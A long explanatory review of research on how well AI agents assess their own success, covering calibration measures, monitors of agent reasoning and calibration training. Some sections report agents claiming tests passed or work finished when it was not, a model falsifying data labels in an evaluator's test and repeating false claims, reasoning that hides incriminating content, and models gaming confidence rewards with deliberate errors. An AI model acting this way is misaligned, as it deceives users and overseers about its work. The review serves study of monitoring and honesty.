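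Writing a patch doesn't by itself consistently raise or lower a model's estimate that the patch will work. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%. GPT's patches worked more often over the full set of tasks, which could account for some of the difference. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% versus 72% for its own.

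Differences in difficulty can inflate AUROC. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. An agent that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones will have an AUROC of 0.90, even if it has no idea how its current attempt is going. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, the same ability gives an AUROC of only 0.60. Forecasts will therefore look better in a study with a wide mix of difficulty than in one with uniformly hard tasks.

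The studies differed greatly in how much their tasks varied in difficulty. GLM-4.7 succeeded in 91% of attempts at the easiest group of BrowseComp questions and 5% at the hardest, whereas SWE-bench Pro consists mainly of tasks that are hard for all the models tested. The contrast was even sharper in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, which came only from tasks that every model in the original experiment had solved or every model had failed. Comparing several attempts at the same task is the way to separate the effect of difficulty from foresight about a single attempt. Difficulty can't explain all of the late improvement that Li and colleagues found, because AUROC also rose sharply within each difficulty group.

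"Halfway" is also hard to use in practice, because Li and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues both measured progress as a share of the run's total length, which nobody knows until the run is over. An agent that has taken 20 steps might finish after 22 or after 80. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls instead, but they carried forward the last estimate from each finished run, so their later averages mix finished runs with runs still in progress.

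### Why step confidences miss dependent errors

If agents struggle to forecast the outcome of a whole task, it is tempting to multiply their confidence in the separate steps. As in the coin-flip example, the product is wrong when the steps depend on one another. An agent that misreads a bug report will probably edit the wrong file and then test the wrong behaviour, so its errors come in clusters. Lin and colleagues worked out how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds across all runs, R the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and ρ the correlation between those two events. In runs with no earlier error, the step succeeds with probability:

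p + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) / R)

The last factor grows as R falls, so even weak dependence has a larger effect late in a long task. With p at 90% and ρ at 0.1, the conditional probability is 91% when R is 90%, 93% when R is 50%, and 96% when R is 20%. Over ten such steps, multiplying the values of p gives a 35% chance that every step succeeds, but the true chance is about 43%.

The strength of this dependence in practice is uncertain. Lin and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in both models they tested in the household simulation ALFWorld. In chains of questions that shared some text, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was small. They suspect that dependence is stronger in real agent work because later steps build directly on earlier actions and their results.

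When success at one step makes success at later steps more likely, multiplying the step confidences gives too low an estimate for the whole task, so this dependence can't explain overconfident agents. If the product is much higher than an agent's actual success rate, the step confidences themselves need checking. One could also define a successful step as one after which the whole task can still succeed. The success rates would then multiply correctly by definition, but to judge a step, the agent would already need the forecast of the final outcome that it was supposed to derive from those judgments.

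Lin and colleagues measured stated confidence in agent runs of up to 50 steps and found that it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They recommend calculating calibration separately at each point in the run. If an agent that states 60% confidence succeeds 80% of the time early on but 40% of the time later, pooling equal numbers of early and late statements makes it look perfectly calibrated. Results from later points also need care because only long runs reach them, and those runs may be harder or more troubled than average.

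### Reporting failed work as finished

Most users never see a probability, only a final message such as "Fixed, and all tests pass", which amounts to a claim of near certainty. Such a message can be false because the agent tested the wrong thing and mistakenly believes that its patch works. Better calibration would help with that kind of mistake, but not when the agent knowingly misreports the result, as when it has seen the tests fail and writes that they passed.

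The agent's log can help distinguish honest errors from deliberate misreports. "The bug is fixed" may simply be a mistake, but "I ran the tests" describes the agent's own action, and the log shows whether it happened. If the log contradicts the claim, that is strong evidence of a deliberate misreport, but not proof, since an agent may lose track of what it did in a long session. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports agents that ran into obstacles, withheld their failures from the user, and claimed to have carried out operations they hadn't. The study compares these agents to employees who hide bad news from a manager.

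Developers' recent figures suggest that false reports have become less common, but they give no single rate for ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports about completed actions, checks or work still under way. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. Tasks chosen this way can't show how often users encounter false reports.

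A simulation based on real work comes closer. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. Overstated confidence and overclaimed success are typical of this category, but it covers many other kinds of misbehaviour, so false claims of completion account for only part of the 13.62%. The monitor also relied on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see.

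OpenAI's card also includes a clearer case of a model knowingly misreporting. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put models in a simulated research project about AI welfare where they could falsify data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't consider the low rate substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because GPT-6 Astra so often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

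Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a similar measure from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65.2% probably means that this test, too, puts models in situations that invite a false summary. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's results.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes another part of the same card, which covers 886 sessions of internal use and six recurring patterns of failure. In these sessions, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. This behaviour falls between a mistake and a lie, because the agent may not know that its claim is false but has every reason to know that it never checked.

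The later Mythos 5.1 knowingly told falsehoods when a system prompt asked for them. Anthropic says its monitoring of the model found no long-term strategic deception.

Comparing the final message with the log would catch an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran. But if the agent truthfully reports passing tests that don't cover the fault, the message will match the log, and someone has to judge the work itself to find the problem.

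## Does a separate monitor judge the reasoning better than the model itself?

A separate monitor can judge work better than the model that did it, especially if the monitor is a stronger model or has evidence the original model lacked. But it also adds computation, and often information, that could have improved the results without any monitoring. The fairest test compares the monitor with another use of the same resources.

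### What monitors read and calculate

One design uses a second agent to monitor the first. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, split a system into workers, which attempt the task, and a controller, which decides what they do next. The controller keeps a short written record of progress and judges each candidate answer it reviews. In Xu's *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), the second agent follows fixed rules instead. If the first agent repeats the same call three times or takes unusually long, for example, the second predicts failure and hands the task to a person.

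Putting the monitoring into the prompt takes fewer resources. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) told a model to plan, check its intermediate steps as it worked, and compare the result with the plan. The same model does all of this in one response, so it is hardly a separate monitor.

A program can detect repetition without a language model. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, built an agent that operates Android phones, with a loop detector that records each screen and the action taken on it. The detector warns the agent when a screen-action pair recurs, when an action leaves the screen unchanged, or when the agent cycles between a few screens. If it triggers again before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the current subgoal as failed and forces a new plan.

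A monitor can also read the model's activations. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a probe on one layer of the small model Gemma 4 E4B to estimate whether its reasoning had started to loop, drift or stall. The probe added no measurable running time. A prompted version, in which the model reviewed its last three steps at every second step, added about 11%.

### Comparing uncertainty with the evidence

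An agent searching the web should be uncertain when the pages it finds support different answers, and confident when they all agree. If its uncertainty doesn't match the evidence, something may be wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this idea in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*.

After each search, the monitor groups the top five documents by similarity of meaning and calculates:

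search entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the retrieved evidence in group i. If the five documents count equally, the search entropy is 0 when all are in one group, 0.50 when they split four to one, and 1.61 when each is in its own group.

Reasoning entropy uses the same formula on the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, averaged over the reasoning in that step. From steps in past successful runs, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts one from the other:

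expected reasoning entropy = a × search entropy + b

The monitor raises an alarm when the actual reasoning entropy is more than two standard deviations above or below this prediction. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 5% of steps in successful runs will trigger an alarm, so a successful run of 20 steps has roughly a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm only triggers a check by a critic model, which can find that nothing is wrong, so false alarms are less of a problem than they would be if each one interrupted the agent.

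The critic compares the current step with two similar steps from successful runs and two from failed ones. Each comes with a lesson that GPT-5.2 wrote when the researchers built this memory from 500 earlier runs. If the critic finds an error, it gives the agent a suggestion. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of search questions:

| | Agent alone | Critic at every step | Entropy alarm, critic and memory |
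|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

For the two agents that Sun and colleagues timed, the full system took 3% to 7% longer than the agent alone, while a critic at every step took 12% to 22% longer. The gain therefore still holds when running time is taken into account. But these times exclude the 500 earlier runs and GPT-5.2's work on them, which gave the full system lessons that the every-step critic didn't have.

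The memory seems to matter more than the comparison of entropies. On 100 questions from one of the four sets, Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 51 correctly alone and 62 with the full system. Removing the memory from the full system lowered the score to 53, while removing search entropy lowered it to 57. The other two agents lost two and four correct answers without search entropy. All three agents did worse without it, but differences this small could easily be chance. Giving the agent the same lessons at random steps would show whether the timing of the alarms matters.

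The grouping may also miss real disagreement. Two pages that differ only in the date they give would probably be grouped together, because most of their meaning is the same. If all five pages repeat the same false claim and the agent believes it, both entropies will be low and there will be no alarm.

### What coherence scores miss

Other monitors score the coherence of the reasoning, usually by looking for contradictions, departures from the plan or loops. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCrit, which pools the claims from an answer, a review of it and a critique, then looks for pairs that can't both be true. Elenjical and colleagues look for departures from the plan by having the model predict features of the answer, such as its likely range, and checking the result against them.

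Khan and Khan measure looping by word overlap. They divide the number of distinct words that two consecutive steps share by the number that appear in either, so two steps that share 30 out of 100 distinct words score 0.3. This is only a rough guide, because a careful check of a calculation will repeat many of the same words, and an agent can repeat the same reasoning in different words.

None of these scores will detect a mistake that the agent makes once and then sticks to. Suppose an agent needs a company's 2024 revenue, accidentally copies the 2023 figure and uses it throughout a report. Its later steps agree with the figure, it follows its plan and it doesn't repeat itself. MetaCrit could even preserve the mistake, because it treats a claim that appears in the answer, the review and the critique as a consensus.

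Measures of how quickly a system recovers have the same limitation. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) measures how long a group of agents takes to detect drift and return to coherent work, and says that this doesn't assess accuracy. One of its scores is calculated by dividing the average recovery time by the average time between faults, then subtracting the result from 1. A system that recovers in five seconds and then runs for 100 seconds before the next fault scores 0.95, even if it always returns to the same wrong conclusion.

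### How much the monitoring itself adds

When Favreau and colleagues removed their loop detector, the success rate on 90 phone tasks, each attempted twice, went from 79.4% to 80.0% (95% interval for the change, −5.0 to +6.1 points). The detector had triggered in only 22 of a wider set of 232 runs, so it had few chances to help. Loops accounted for 20 of the 105 failures in a simpler single-agent version. The rest of the full system probably prevented most of these loops, but the full system also took about twice as long per task as the single-agent version.

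The evidence for Khan and Khan's companion is weak for different reasons. Across six tasks with three runs each, the probe version, which adds no running time, raised quality by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, and the prompted version raised it by 0.05. But the model graded its own work, and the probe had learned from only 32 steps, three of which the prompted companion had labelled as degraded. In some experiments, quality matched or beat the baseline even though the companion never intervened, which suggests that the scores were noisy.

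They also report that companions help on tasks prone to looping and can hurt performance on structured ones. For the prompted companion, their summary gives average effects of +0.37 and −0.29 for the two kinds of task, but their results for the individual tasks average −0.06 and −0.03. The prompted companion did not improve two smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. They didn't test the probe on these models, and the quality score for them mostly reflected length and completeness.

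MetaCrit separates a monitor, which only assesses the answer, from a controller, which criticises and corrects it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, MetaCrit raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 70.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 94.1%. Accuracy fell to 75.3% without the monitor and 76.6% without the controller. But removing either part also removes one of MetaCrit's four model calls, so fewer calls may explain some of the drop. MetaCrit also costs five times as much as ordinary reasoning.

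A fairer comparison is with a method that simulates several experts, because its cost is closer to MetaCrit's ($1.60 per 1,000 questions against $2.00). That method scored 89.4%, which reduces MetaCrit's lead from 24 points to 5. On 50 questions with counterintuitive answers, MetaCrit led by one question. Four other methods that monitor and revise every answer did worse on TruthfulQA than ordinary reasoning.

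Elenjical and colleagues' prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 80.7% to 69.6% and left Qwen3-8B's at about 92%. Human readers still found Qwen's reasoning with this prompt more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons. Some of that trust may have been justified, since Qwen recovered from half of its roughly 24 errors with this prompt and from 16% of roughly 43 with the other prompts. These samples are small, though, and the extra checks didn't make Qwen's mathematics answers more accurate overall.

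Dahal and colleagues ran the best test of a separate controller under an equal limit on model calls. They compared it with a single agent that directed the same workers, and counted the controller's own calls toward the limit. The version with the controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4 to 9.2 points. However, the single agent often stopped early. With GPT-5.5 on a programming benchmark, it used only 18% of its 1,200 calls, so part of the controller's advantage came from continuing to work.

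Monitoring also has to improve results enough to outweigh its overhead. With a limit of 400 calls on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. With a limit of 1,200 calls, it scored 1.9 points higher with the controller.

The controller was sometimes a much better judge than the workers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote olympiad proofs, the workers' confidence in their own output had an AUROC of 0.55, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. Both ran on the same model, so using a separate judge can help even if the model is the same. But the controller could also compare attempts and read critiques, so it had more information than a worker rating its own proof. The gap in AUROC was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

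Xu reports that monitoring raised an agent's success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%. The monitor handed over only three of 517 runs to a person, and one of those succeeded, so handovers can't explain the 44 additional successes. The average run without monitoring took 10 microseconds, far too short for a call to a language model, so the experiment is weak evidence about real agents.

Even a monitor that predicts failure well may not improve results. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, though its test data came from only 21 tasks. When the critic could undo an agent's latest action, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on a set of research questions fell from 64% to 38%. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate, so the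 critic's choice of when to intervene made little difference.

### Does a different model make different mistakes?

A monitor that runs on the same model as the worker may share the false belief behind a mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this by having 21 chat and reasoning models from four families judge answers from themselves, from relatives and from other families. The main measure was:

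verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right and 12 wrong answers, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 82%, a gain of 22 points.

Gains were largest when models judged answers from other model families and smallest when they judged their own. Extra calls can't explain this difference, because every judgement took one call. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. We would expect this if related models make the same errors.

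Some of the difference may also arise because a strong model judging itself has few errors to remove, whereas the other families it judges include weaker models. In the example above, the same verifier would gain only 3 points if the answering model were right 95% of the time. A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how easily errors can be detected depends on the model that made them, and that a larger verifier sometimes brings no benefit when it judges a strong model's answers.

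A different model also needs to be good enough. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared the answering model's own entropy with two scores based on a second model's probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for each, using whichever of the two second-model scores did better:

| Answering model (accuracy) | Second model (accuracy) | Own entropy | Second model's score |
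|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-270M (10%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-7B (39%) | Mistral-7B (66%) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-7B (59%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B (66%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The second model helped when it was much more accurate than the answering model. When the two were about equally accurate, the answering model's own uncertainty was the better guide, even though the models came from different families.

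### Fresh contexts, outside evidence and tests

Starting a new session removes the conversation that led to an answer but keeps the same model. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a fresh session found 27% of the errors, compared with 28% for a single review in the original session and 23% for a second review in the original session.

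The first version of the study reported that the fresh session beat every alternative. Song later excluded one run with unverifiable records and averaged over the others, and only the advantage over a second review in the same session remained significant. This is some evidence that an additional review is better done in a new session, but not that a fresh session beats an ordinary first review. The language of the reviews also differed between the fresh session and the second review in the same session.

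A fresh session can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but outside evidence can. The clearest result is from Tran's trivia experiment, where one retrieved sentence corrected most persistent errors if it contained the answer but few if it didn't. The evidence from agents is less clear. Favreau and colleagues had a model check every requirement of a task against the state of the phone before finishing. Removing this check lowered success by 3.3 points, which was within the margin of error.

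A program can check an agent's work without relying on any model's judgment. For example, after the phone agent typed text into a field, a program read the field back and compared it with the intended text. The program found 14 mismatches in 387 checks, but detecting them helped little because the agent went on to enter the right text in only two of those cases. Removing the comparison had almost no effect on success.

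The best evidence for code is that GPT-5.2 kept improving its programs over several rounds when *ExeCRE* used the results of running them. But a test the model writes may be based on the same misreading of the task as its program, so tests that someone else wrote from the original requirements are a more independent check.

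## Can training make self-assessment reliable?

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Under this rule, a wrong guess scores the same as not answering. OpenAI's paper on hallucination describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three tries. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores slightly more on average than "I don't know", which gets nothing.

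The rule also doesn't reward a model for reporting doubt, since a wrong answer marked "99% sure" earns the same zero as one marked "10% sure". It doesn't improve confidence measured by token probabilities either. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined a model's sampled answers before training and found that almost all had probabilities extremely close to 1, whether right or wrong. Training that only reinforces some of the model's own attempts therefore had few low-probability answers to reinforce.

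### A reward for stating the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

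If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term lowers the average score unless q equals p, so the model scores best by stating the true probability. If p is 0.3, the average score is 0.09 for stating 30%, 0.05 for stating 50%, and −0.27 for stating 90%. A model that states the true probability scores p² on average, which grows with p, so it also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

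Without that second property, a confidence reward can encourage a model to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which is always perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. This strategy earns zero or nearly zero under each of the rewards below. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

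| Reward | Average for an honest attempt at p = 0.3 | When a deliberate error earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier | +0.09 | Never |
| Correctness plus double-weight Brier | −0.12 | p below 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | p below about 65% |
| Brier alone | −0.21 | Any p below 100% |

Tan and colleagues found that models trained with vulnerable rewards can learn to cheat in this way on selected questions from ordinary datasets, while rewards like the one in the top row resisted it. Using a resistant reward is therefore a good answer to the worry that models will game a confidence reward, at least for this form of gaming.

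They also connect these rewards to quizzes that penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. Stating 60% confidence is like answering every quiz with a threshold below 60% and skipping the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward safe from this kind of hacking is a weighted total of the scores on such quizzes, possibly with a fixed bonus for being right. RLCR's reward gives the quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t).

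### Results on new questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
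|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR hardly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, and it outperformed the separate classifier by the widest margin on the unfamiliar datasets. The reward seems to matter more than the prompt, because asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty in the same way lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34.

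The rise in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower its stated confidence on every question, but later studies found much smaller rises. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained the same model with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on six datasets of other kinds. ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. For the newer Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.22 and AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.66. Training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA instead of mathematics raised its AUROC on other questions from 0.53 to 0.57. Damani and colleagues reported 0.68, though on different test questions.

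In Lee and Lee's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was also about two percentage points less accurate in mathematics when trained with RLCR than when trained with a reward for correctness alone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes such losses to a conflict between the training updates that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration, and proposes optimising the two separately.

Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second confidence figure in its reasoning. The reward penalises any gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and penalises the confidence stated in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on unfamiliar questions to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54. Because of the extra penalties, the model gets the highest reward by stating a confidence somewhat below the true probability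 that its answer is right. Lowering stated confidence in this way will improve the ECE of any model that is overconfident on new questions, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for the weak gains in discrimination. Reinforcement learning can only use the confidence figures that a model tries, and fewer than 5% of the answers they sampled from three untrained models came with confidence below 50%. They prove that, for the same benefit in reward, the training pressure to state a figure more often is proportional to how often the model already states it. A figure that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gets a fiftieth of the pressure of one that appears in half.

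During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, did not rise. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the model starts out using the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 test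 sets, this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar. This is the best evidence so far that the lack of improvement in AUROC comes partly from the training procedure and can be fixed.

### Training agents on the outcome of the whole task

An agent needs to forecast how its task will end, which can depend on dozens of later steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to make this forecast in the household simulation ALFWorld. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. It made six attempts at each task. After each attempt, Hathidara labelled every step with the result and scored each forecast, mostly using the Brier score. The agent was also rewarded for success, so it would not benefit from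 failing on purpose to make the outcome certain.

Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the success rate stayed close to the original 20%. In a control that rewarded the agent for writing its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy, ECE didn't improve.

Much of the fall in ECE came from the agents learning that failure was common. Their average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so some barely beat that constant forecast.

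Two of the versions also gave a bonus for avoiding extreme figures, to stop the agent from stating only 0% or 100%. With that bonus, an agent with no chance of success gets the highest reward by stating about 14%. This may explain why these versions ended with an ECE of about 0.11, compared with about 0.05 for the two that rewarded variation between forecasts instead.

To find out what else the agent had learned, Hathidara calculated AUROC in several ways. The pooled figure compares forecasts from every step of successful attempts with those from every step of failed ones. Forecasts can score well on it by reflecting how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how long it has run, since long attempts tend to fail. Averaging the forecasts for each task and comparing tasks isolates the effect of difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes that effect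 and tests whether the agent can predict how a particular attempt will end. Restricting those comparisons to the same step number also removes the effect of length.

A score that only counts steps matched or beat every trained agent over whole attempts, but it fell to chance when Hathidara used only the first three steps. Those early steps are therefore the better test:

| AUROC | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
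|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The agent mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a separate check without random sampling, the untrained agent had stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. It ranked tasks well only after seeing the results of its first actions, whereas the trained agents could do so to some extent from the start. No version showed a statistically significant gain in ranking attempts at the same task, so none met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. That comparison had little statistical power, though, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training.

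This pattern makes sense given how the agent learns. If all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step of every attempt. That teaches the agent that the task is hard, but not how a promising attempt differs from a bad one.

Results were more promising in the text-adventure game TextWorld. AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the improvement disappeared over whole attempts. The agent's success rate also rose from 15% to 26%, so it was learning to play better while it learned to forecast. In a third environment, the simulated shop WebShop, the agent succeeded too rarely for the results to support a conclusion. Each version in ALFWorld was trained only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

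### What models learn about their own accuracy

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to predict its accuracy directly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each trained model had to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The researchers tested the models on topics left out of the training.

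Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, rising for every model on every dataset. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe attached to the end of the network. The fine-tuning also left the trained copies unable to answer questions, so they resemble separate predictors more than models reporting doubt about their own work.

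The researchers then compared the predictions with true accuracy and with output consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high consistency and an accuracy near zero.

Whether the models' predictions tracked accuracy or consistency depended more on the questions than on the model. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predictions mostly followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were less familiar, predictions followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.

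The training taught models to estimate both how often they are right on familiar kinds of question and how settled they are on an answer. Only the second ability carried over to unfamiliar subjects. It also appeared earlier in training and remained when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where the ability to track accuracy mostly disappeared. So this kind of training will help with questions on which a model is unsettled. On unfamiliar subjects, though, the model will still give high confidence to false answers it is settled on, which repeated sampling also misses.

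*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence that training makes use of a signal the model already has. They used the same reward as RLCR, written in a different form, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The starting ECE is doubtful, because the same results give an overconfidence gap of 0.523, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. The fall in the Brier score, from 0.504 to 0.166, is more informative. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would give a score of about 0.23, so the model must have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

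Before any correction, 88.5% of the model's wrong answers had confidence above 50%. Training reduced this to 3.2%, while two forms of temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence after training, reduced it to 69.4% and 53.4%.

Training changed little inside the model. The researchers found that the overall structure of the activations at the confidence figure was nearly identical in every layer before and after training. The probabilities of the words in the reasoning also hardly changed. Training mainly affected the model's choice of digits for its confidence figure. The model had tended towards high digits after both right and wrong answers, but after training it shifted towards low digits for many of the wrong ones. When the researchers instead trained a model to insert a marker of doubt during its reasoning, the later layers changed much more. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence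 training sharpens an existing signal. If so, this training can make a model report doubts it previously left out, but it may not help with mistakes that leave no trace in the activations.

### Training only on successful reasoning

Some developers improve a model by having it solve problems, keeping the solutions that reach the right answer, fine-tuning the model on them and repeating the process. This method, called STaR, never shows the model an example of its own failures. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that it therefore makes models overconfident. Their alternative, EpiCaR, also keeps the wrong solutions, but only to train the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. The probability of "yes", as a share of the two, serves as the model's confidence. The table shows their results on competition mathematics:

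| | AUROC: before | STaR | EpiCaR | ECE: before | STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
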